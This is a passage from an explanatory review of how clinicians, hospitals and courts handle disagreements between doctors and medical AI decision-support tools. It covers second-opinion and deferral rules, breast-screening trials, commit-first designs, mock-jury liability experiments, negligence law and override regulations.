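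Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that the rule moves responsibility for a tool's safety from its developers to doctors who already have little time or attention to spare. The sepsis tool in the first section raised 182 alerts for 1,000 patients. If a nurse needs five minutes to check each alert, the checks take about 15 hours, and 142 of them find nothing. The experiments on reliance also support this argument, since the nurses and doctors who judged written recommendations accepted half of the wrong ones even with nothing else to attend to. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Who's really in the loop?*, published in The Lancet, that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to a cursory approval.

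Both articles argue that a hospital can't count on the clinician as its safety system, though neither argues for following the tool. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that turns this criticism into requirements. A clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Adam Hart had the knowledge and the time to see that fluids were dangerous for his patient, but as a nurse under a charge nurse's orders he had little authority. His objection changed the treatment because a physician happened to overhear it.

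Patients can also disagree with a tool. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 heart specialists and 20 heart patients in the Netherlands about a tool that uses routine records to rule out narrowed heart arteries. Many in both groups doubted that a low estimated risk would reassure patients, who might want a scan anyway. The paper lists overruling the tool among the ethical questions that remain open. The participants, interviewed in 2020 and 2021, had not used the tool, so their answers are expectations.

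### Asking another physician

Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement" under which the hospital must get a second opinion from another physician if an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the physician in charge. The second opinion must come from a physician because two doctors can give each other reasons, learn from the exchange and share responsibility for the result, which in their view a doctor and an AI tool cannot do.

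Having another physician settle disagreements improves accuracy if that physician's errors are independent of the first's. Suppose that a physician and a tool are each right about 85% of patients and make unrelated errors. They are both right about 72% of patients, both wrong about 2%, and disagree on about 26%. If another physician, also right 85% of the time, settles the disagreements, about 94% of the final answers are correct. But doctors trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes. If the other physician is right only half the time when the first one is wrong, accuracy falls to about 90%. If he always repeats his colleague's answer, it falls to 85%. A hospital that wants the benefit should therefore show him the case without telling him which answer came from the physician and which from the tool.

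The extra work this rule creates depends on the tool. In the lung clot study, radiologists and the tool disagreed on about 3% of scans, so the hospitals would have needed about one extra reading for every 30 scans. On the imaginary sepsis ward, a clinician who dismissed the false alerts would trigger 142 second opinions for every 1,000 patients.

Pozzi and colleagues argue that the rule doesn't suit Dr Parker's case. Treatment for a lung clot works only if it starts promptly, they write, so waiting for a colleague could harm the patient. The colleague might also recommend a third treatment, leaving three opinions to choose from. The objection about time seems overstated, because the patient is stable, one of the two options is to wait and watch, and a telephone call to a specialist takes minutes. The second objection is stronger. Another reader can break a tie over a diagnosis, but there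 may be no correct answer to how much bleeding risk this patient should accept.

The rule also doesn't require a review when the physician and the tool agree, so in the calculation above, nobody looks again at the 2% of patients about whom both are wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this false confirmation, because the tool's agreement makes a mistaken doctor more certain. Checking a random sample of the cases where they agree would catch some of these errors, but it would require more second opinions.

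### Dividing the cases in advance

The other rules start after a disagreement has happened. A hospital can also avoid many disagreements by deciding beforehand who judges what. Eric Topol, a cardiologist, and Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers in the chest X-ray experiment, argued for this in an editorial that RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises. They describe three arrangements:

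- The AI tool goes first, for example by assembling the patient's history from the record, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first, and the tool does complementary work such as drafting the report.
- The hospital allocates cases. The tool handles some entirely, radiologists handle others, and both work on the rest.

A hospital could switch between these arrangements. A trauma centre might let the tool read chest X-rays first overnight and have doctors go first when they are teaching trainees. Topol and Rajpurkar proposed testing the scheme in pilot programmes. The strongest evidence for it at the time was the indirect finding that mixing the roles had worked badly. The calculation from the chest X-ray experiment also favours separating the roles, since it left many cases to the tool or the radiologist alone.

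Developers can also have software learn from past cases which decisions to give the tool and which to give clinicians, an approach known as learned deferral. For each range of the tool's scores, the software compares how often the tool and the clinicians were right. Suppose that on past scans with scores near zero, the tool was right 99% of the time and clinicians 97%, but on scans with middling scores, the tool was right 55% of the time and clinicians 80%. The software would then assign new scans with scores near zero to the tool and those with middling scores to clinicians. If a missed disease is worse than a false alarm, developers give it more weight in the comparison.

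Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, tested a system that defers some cases to clinicians. It needed only the AI tool's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each patient, not the images. On mammograms from the United Kingdom, it produced 25% fewer false positives than two readers with an arbitrator, missed no more cancers, and would have cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. These figures were calculated from past cases, and radiologists who receive only the difficult scans may perform differently.

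Learned deferral would not help Dr Parker. It relies on records of who was right in past cases, and a single patient's outcome can't establish that when the dispute is about treatment. Separating the roles would fit better. PE-TER could report the clot's size and position, list the earlier bleeding and the kidney disease, and leave the treatment to Dr Parker and the patient. She would have no recommendation to disagree with, but she would also lose the chance to learn from it.

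### What breast screening shows

Breast screening is the best place to study these rules. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently and a consensus meeting settles the doubtful ones, so the programmes had a procedure for disputes long before AI. Most of the women are healthy, so AI could save a lot of routine reading, and a biopsy gives a firm answer for the women who have one.

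MASAI, a randomised trial in southwest Sweden, enrolled more than 105,000 women in 2021 and 2022. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the other half, an AI tool called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for the riskier mammograms, the tool's marks on suspicious areas. The score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but the radiologists still decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

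*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study was not randomised, because the 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use the AI software, so the researchers used statistical weighting to make the two groups comparable. The software marked more than half of the mammograms as normal before anyone read them. If a radiologist recorded a mammogram as clear but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert that the researchers call the safety net showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to look again.

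| | MASAI with AI | MASAI without | PRAIM with AI | PRAIM without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | 260,739 | 202,355 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back per 1,000 | 21 | 19 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of those called back who had cancer | about 30% | about 25% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

In both studies, radiologists found more cancers with the tool and called back about as many women. In MASAI, they also did 44% fewer readings. Some small tumours would never have harmed the woman, so finding more cancers isn't always a benefit. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed clear. In the final MASAI results, published in The Lancet in early 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This showed that the new procedure was not appreciably worse,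 which was what the trial set out to test, but the lower rate with AI could be due to chance. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without.

MASAI tests a whole procedure, so its results don't show who was right when a radiologist and the tool disagreed. The safety net in PRAIM gives more direct evidence. It raised an alert for about 4,000 mammograms that a radiologist had called clear. Radiologists changed their minds about roughly 1,080 of them, which led to 541 women being called back, of whom 204 (38%) had cancer. By contrast, about 8,000 mammograms that the tool had marked as normal still went to a consensus meeting, and the programme called back about 1,900 of those women, of whom 20 (1%) had cancer.

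The tool did well on these figures, but always deferring to it would have been a poor rule. Calling back all 4,000 women would have led to many needless tests, since known cancers were about 5% of the alerts. A second look took the radiologist about a minute. If the tool had decided alone, the 20 cancers it marked as normal would have gone unnoticed, at least until later. The researchers had no data on interval cancers, so nobody knows how many of the women whose alerts the radiologists rejected had one.

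In a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI tool separately judged mammograms from 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed whether to call the woman back. One radiologist with the tool would have found 261 cancers and two radiologists 250, so the tool could replace one radiologist without reducing the number of cancers found. A later analysis found that the radiologists in these discussions dismissed flags raised only by the tool more often than flags raised only by one radiologist, yet cancer was more common among the women called back on the tool's flag. They gave the tool's lone flags too little weight, which is the automation neglect that Agarwal and colleagues thought they saw in chest X-rays.

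All three studies concern only whether a woman needs more tests. The programmes could agree on a procedure because another look takes few resources and a wrong decision can usually be corrected within days or at the next round. Neither is true of Dr Parker's choice of treatment.

### Committing to a view first

The safety net in PRAIM activates only after the radiologist has recorded her own reading. Designers call this a commit-first or cognitive forcing design. It is meant to make the user think about the case before the tool's answer can influence her, and it leaves a record of her initial judgment.

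*To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 members of the public, who had to change meals to reduce their carbohydrates. In one design, people decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their decision. Together, the forcing designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than ordinary suggestions with explanations did. But participants least liked the designs that helped them most, and the designs worked best for people who enjoy effortful thinking. A hospital that lets clinicians choose their own display may therefore lose the benefit.

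The evidence from clinicians is less favourable. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the tool's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less willing to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording an answer first did not take them longer, but it seems to have made them more attached to their own view without making them better at judging when to give it up.

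The earlier experiments also had mixed results. The dermatology study favoured having clinicians answer before seeing the advice, while the trial by Everett and colleagues slightly favoured showing the advice first. Answering first is therefore better suited to tasks where the tool's errors are dangerous or frequent, and less suited to tasks where the tool is reliable.

Dr Parker would benefit from writing down her plan before she opens PE-TER's recommendation. If she notes that she prefers monitoring because the clot is small and the patient has bled before and fears bleeding, she can check each reason against the tool's inputs.

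### Telling disagreements apart

Pozzi and colleagues think that each of these rules can be right for some disagreements, but that they all share the same mistaken assumptions: that every disagreement must be resolved, that the more authoritative party should prevail, that agreement is unproblematic, and that a doctor and a tool that disagree are opponents.

Pozzi and colleagues use the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition of authority, in which an authority's word gives people a reason both to believe something and to disregard their other evidence. A clinician would treat PE-TER as an authority if she dropped her worry about bleeding because of the tool's output. Most AI tools don't deserve that status, according to Pozzi and colleagues, because their output is one piece of evidence to consider alongside the rest. Clinicians don't deserve it either, since a doctor whose word is final learns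 nothing from the tool.

One proposed rule is to ask what the disagreement is about. The doctor and the tool may have different evidence, may weigh the same evidence differently, or may want different things for the patient. Invented numbers show how each of these can lead to the same dispute. Suppose that 3 of 100 patients like this one have another serious clot without treatment, and that a full dose of blood thinners reduces this to 1. The dose also causes a major bleed in 4 of 100 patients who have bled before, but in only 1 of 100 who haven't. Dr Parker counts a clot and a bleed as equally bad. She expects the dose to prevent 2 clots and cause 4 bleeds, so she prefers monitoring.

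PE-TER could arrive at the full dose by any of these routes:

- It never received the history of bleeding, so it expects 1 bleed and not 4. Dr Parker has better evidence and should override it.
- It has the history, but most of its past patients had larger clots, so it estimates that the dose prevents 6 clots. Dr Parker should look at the research on small clots, because she or the tool may be wrong about a fact.
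- It agrees with all her figures, but its developers counted a clot as three times as bad as a bleed. Preventing 2 clots is then worth 6 bleeds, which outweighs the 4 that the dose causes. No research will settle this, and the patient's opinion matters most.

A recommendation given without its inputs and estimates looks the same in all of these situations, so there is good reason to ask for them. Pozzi and colleagues add that Dr Parker and PE-TER may both be cautious, with one trying to avoid a clot and the other a bleed.

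They also list responses that the simple rules leave out. A doctor can suspend her judgement, repeat a test, gather more evidence, change the dose, postpone treatment or refer the patient to another specialist. In their example, Dr Parker decides on a short course of blood thinners, which they present as a decision improved by the tool. The tool may have improved it, but a compromise isn't safer just because it lies between two opinions. A short course still exposes the patient to some risk of bleeding, and it may not protect against clots for long enough to justify that risk. If the tool disagreed with her only because it lacked the patient's bleeding history, moving halfway towards its advice would have been a mistake.

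The claim that some disagreements need no resolution means only that the question of who was right can stay open. Dr Parker still has to do something tonight, and monitoring is itself a decision. She can choose monitoring, record that the tool recommended the full dose, decide which signs would change her mind, and scan the patient again. Pozzi and colleagues say that a disagreement about treatment also gives her new duties. She has to tell the patient about the clot, which she and PE-TER agree on, and be open about the uncertainty over what to do.

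They conclude that hospitals should not adopt one standard protocol for all disagreements. The breast-screening studies suggest a limit to that advice. A standard procedure worked there because every dispute was about the same question and the response was another look at the scan. A hospital could have such a procedure for disputed scans and still leave treatment disputes like Dr Parker's to the doctor and the patient.

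## Liability and hospital protocols

Following or overriding a tool affects the clinician as well as the patient. She may need a doctor's permission to override it, risk discipline if she is wrong, or face a lawsuit years later. These pressures can lead her to follow advice she would reject on medical grounds.

### A sepsis protocol for a patient with leukaemia

Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse who criticised the BioButton, described such a case to The Wall Street Journal in 2023. According to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review, an alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis. She was sure it was wrong because the algorithm had not accounted for his leukaemia. She said that hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert, that she needed a physician's approval to override it, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew his blood, although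 this exposed him to infection and could add to his costs. The test was negative for sepsis.

UC Davis told the newspaper that such protocols are recommended but not required, and that a nurse who feels strongly that one makes no sense for her patient should use her judgement and contact the physician. It said the hospital does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm "unless it is something that is blatantly against standards of care". In both accounts, the nurse has to involve a physician, and she can't know beforehand whether her managers will see a skipped sepsis protocol as a breach of those standards.

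The negative test doesn't show that drawing blood was a mistake. People with leukaemia are prone to infection, and most sepsis alerts are false even when the tool is useful. A blood test is also a far smaller intervention than the fluids that Adam Hart refused to give a dialysis patient. Beebe's complaint is more convincing as one about incentives, because drawing the blood shifted the risk from her to the patient.

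National Nurses United, a nurses' union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of these roughly 250 nurses, 17% could override the algorithm, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The 24% figure is weak evidence of how often the tools were wrong, because the nurses themselves judged which prompts were bad and the union campaigns for legal limits on these tools. The answers about permission are more useful, because nurses know whether they need it.

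### Mock juries and the finding that the AI caught

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a test of how jurors might treat a radiologist who disagreed with an AI tool. Michael Bernstein, a radiology professor at Brown, led the study. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two invented lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One didn't mention AI, and the others varied whether the AI had detected the abnormality and whether participants learned the tool's error rate. The table gives results for the brain bleed.

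| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and participants learned its error rate | about 33% |
| It detected the bleed | 72.9% |

In the chest case, the patient died of lung cancer. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had detected the cancer, again a higher share than when the AI agreed with the radiologist.

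The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of the tool's "no bleed" answers that are wrong. Participants who learned it were more lenient toward the radiologist, perhaps because it reminded them that good readers also miss things. When the AI had caught the bleed, learning the share of the tool's flags that are false also helped the radiologist. Even if most flags are false, a jury hears only about the patient whose flag the radiologist was wrong to reject, because patients do not sue over false flags that their doctor dismissed.

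In a later experiment, the team tested whether a second look protects the radiologist from liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants read about a missed brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the flag, and in the other she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, and 53% when she read it twice. The university describes the first finding as "almost 50% more likely", but the increase from 53% to 75% is about 40%. The difference is much larger than chance would produce in a group of this size.

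Both radiologists reached the same wrong answer, so the extra reading changed only how participants judged the radiologist who did it. It works as a defence only if she can prove she did it. The lung clot software that Goldsmith-Pinkham and his colleagues studied, for example, kept no record of a first reading.

These experiments are useful for comparing groups, but they don't predict verdicts well. Participants read a short summary and didn't hear opposing experts or deliberate with other jurors. Most malpractice cases also settle before trial, though lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

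The results do suggest how legal risk could change medical decisions. The hospital described earlier thinks a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so it should act when the risk is above 10%. If a doctor there counts a lawsuit over a missed flag as another nine units of harm, her threshold falls to 1/(1 + 18), or about 5%. She will then order tests for patients whose risk is between 5% and 10%, although by the hospital's weighting the tests do them more harm than good. Bernstein fears this kind of defensive medicine, which adds costs and anxiety, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists the claim that AI increases defensive testing as an untested hypothesis.

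### Accepted and rejected treatment advice

Other researchers have asked the same question about treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a woman with ovarian cancer was harmed after chemotherapy. An AI tool had recommended either the standard 900 mg dose or an unusual 4,500 mg dose, and the physician had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new samples from the United States and Germany.

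| Dose the physician gave | Dose the AI advised | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the third rating by German physicians as 60.07, but its other statistics fit 6.07.)

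Every sample rated the physician's decision higher on average when the AI had recommended it, whichever dose the physician gave. In 2020, the AI's support raised ratings by about 1.2 points, and giving the standard dose raised them by about 0.7. American participants that year judged a physician who gave five times the normal dose on the AI's advice more reasonable than one who gave the normal dose against it. By 2023, the AI's support raised Americans' ratings by only about 0.4 points, and they judged those two physicians about equally reasonable. Tacconelli and colleagues stress that the pattern held up, but the effect shrank by about two thirds.

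The study included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts appointed by the court, whereas American juries usually choose between experts hired by each side. The physicians were more lenient overall, and they rated accepting the unusual dose as highly as accepting the standard one. The 248 physicians analyzed came from four academic hospitals and may not resemble the experts whom courts choose. All the samples judged the same cancer case, in which the patient had already been harmed. A doctor deciding what to do also has to consider how likely each option is to cause harm, which can matter more than how a jury would later judge the decision.

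### Negligence in four situations

To win a malpractice case, a patient must prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care, that the care fell below the accepted standard, and that this failure caused her injury. In English law, the cases *Bolam* (1957) and *Bolitho* (1997) set the standard. Even a doctor who made the wrong decision isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept it and that opinion is logically defensible. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) applies these tests to AI advice and proposes how courts should reason, but no court has adopted its analysis as a whole.

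If the clinician follows the tool and the tool is right, the patient gets appropriate care and normally has nothing to sue over. She might still have a claim if a treatment went badly and nobody had told her about a risk that would have changed her choice. Berz thinks such a risk could include a known weakness of the tool in patients like her.

If a clinician follows the tool and the tool is wrong, her liability depends on whether a reasonable clinician would have relied on it. Berz argues that relying on a tool is ordinarily reasonable if a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, has endorsed it. That protection weakens if she uses the tool on patients it wasn't designed for or ignores signs that contradict it. If Hart had given the fluids and the woman's lungs had filled, the visible dialysis catheter would have counted against him, however accurate the tool was on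 average.

The hardest cases are those, like the mock-jury cases, in which the clinician overrides the tool and the tool is right. According to Berz, a patient can't win just by showing that the tool is more accurate than the average doctor, because the doctor in question may be better than average, or the tool may do worse on that kind of patient. Berz would expect a doctor to justify an override only if the tool was lawfully in use, an authoritative body had endorsed it, and its output gave reasons the doctor could understand. The patient must also prove causation. If the brain damage was already irreversible when the radiologist read the scan, missing the bleed did not cause it.

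Finally, a clinician who overrides the tool when it is wrong prevents an error, and the override itself causes no injury. If the treatment she chooses instead harms the patient, a court judges it in the ordinary way. Dr Parker, for example, could defend monitoring a small lung clot by pointing to guidelines that leave the choice to the doctor.

Berz's proposal would protect doctors who override AI tools more than the mock jurors did. Under her proposal, a doctor who overrides a tool with no official endorsement has done nothing wrong. But nearly three quarters of the jurors, who were not told to consider endorsement, sided against a radiologist who had overridden such a tool.

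Records can decide such cases. When a party fails to keep evidence it had a duty to keep, English courts may view the other side's case more favourably. Berz cites a ruling against an employer that hadn't carried out mandatory noise measurements, and argues that the same principle could apply to a hospital that deletes a tool's outputs. She wants clinicians to record both the advice and how they weighed it. A note made at the time, such as "alert reviewed, low blood pressure explained by dialysis", lets a court consider the clinician's reasoning.

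### What courts have decided

Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, searched 803 court cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, in medicine and elsewhere, though few concerned AI. The claims they describe against physicians concern relying on wrong software advice or using devices carelessly, not rejecting correct advice. When Mello and Guha wrote, American courts had therefore largely not addressed the central question of the mock-jury studies.

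The most relevant case is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023). Heart-screening software classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as normal, the physicians followed it, and the patient died weeks later. The court allowed a trial on the claim that the physicians should have scrutinised the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the software's developer, partly because the licence gave physicians the final decision. A developer can thus defend itself by citing a clinician's right to override the software, even if the clinician didn't use it.

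Suing developers is difficult for other reasons too. Courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product, and patients usually have to identify a specific defect in a program whose workings they can't see. Under a doctrine called preemption, clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) blocks state-law injury claims over certain devices. But in *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court upheld the claim that a drug-ordering program's defective screen had led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't.

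HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a law firm's review, finds that no clear framework has emerged for claims against AI developers. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports, citing a September 2026 opinion article, that the first claims in England naming AI as a possible factor have reached NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service. These claims do not establish that AI caused harm.

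### Rules on override and review

The European Union's AI Act treats medical devices as high-risk if they need an outside safety assessment. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse their output. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as Berz notes. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The EU has also withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability, so compensation still depends mostly on national law.

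A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. The FDA explains how it applies this condition in guidance it revised in January 2026. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so the exemption matters mainly for tools that use records and text. The exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians who can check the reasons for a recommendation will do so, but experiments on reliance provide little support for this.

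Few of the laws American states have passed on AI in health care protect a clinician who disagrees with an AI system. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts more than 280 bills on AI in health care introduced in the first half of the year, of which 29 became law in 20 states. Several concern insurers. Georgia, for example, now requires a licensed provider to review and approve an insurer's AI-generated denial, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The firm cites Maine and Arizona as examples of states that also regulate clinicians' own use of AI. Such laws require human involvement in the decision but don't ensure that clinicians can refuse to follow their employer's protocol.

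California has come closer to addressing the problem Beebe described. It has passed the law on clinicians' independent judgement that KFF reported, and lawmakers have considered more specific protections. A bill that the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) reviewed in April would have barred employers from retaliating against workers for overriding a tool within their professional judgement, or for following one that the employer had approved, and would have let workers complain of retaliation to the Labor Commissioner. The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) describes a later version of one such bill, AB 2575, which would require employers to tell workers that they are authorised to override a tool.

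AB 2575 also concerns the defence that helped the developer in *Sampson*. Under the bill, a defendant could no longer argue that a health care worker's failure to override the tool breaks the link between the defendant's own fault and the injury. According to the California Assembly's analysis of what appears to be the same bill, this would apply to anyone who developed, modified or used the tool. The rule could therefore bind hospitals and medical practices as well as software companies, which may help explain why associations of both physicians and hospitals opposed the bill. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Right to Override Act*, would protect professionals who override AI outputs, but it is not law.

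### The proposal for a liability shield

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. The association also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data, according to Bettelheim.

The case for shielding clinicians from liability rests on their limited control over AI tools. A doctor can't inspect a tool's training data and may not have chosen to use the tool. Lawton, Porter and Habli warn in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (2025) that clinicians may become "liability sinks", taking the blame for choices that developers and hospitals made earlier. In their British study, clinicians and the actors who played patients agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. Bettelheim reports that Johns Hopkins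 researchers found people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

One objection to shielding clinicians from liability is that they would have even less reason to check recommendations, when they already often accept wrong ones. Another is that injured patients might be left without compensation, since suing developers is difficult. Compulsory insurance would help only patients who could first prove that the product was at fault. This is often hard because the same injury can involve a bad output, a poorly chosen alert threshold and a clinician who didn't examine the patient.

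A liability shield that covered only harm from following a tool would protect a doctor who followed wrong advice, while one who overrode correct advice could still be sued. Mock jurors already favour doctors who follow the tool, and such a law would increase that advantage. A shield that also covered reasoned overrides would avoid this, and the Californian retaliation clause covers such overrides in employment. Protection could depend on the clinician recording what she saw and why she acted, which would preserve some incentive to check the advice.

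Other arrangements would spread the cost without granting immunity. Mello and Guha suggest that hospitals use their bargaining power to negotiate contracts under which developers pay for errors in the output and hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. Berz raises the possibility of no-fault compensation in defined areas where nobody can establish who caused the harm. Patients would then receive compensation without having to prove that the doctor should have overridden the tool.
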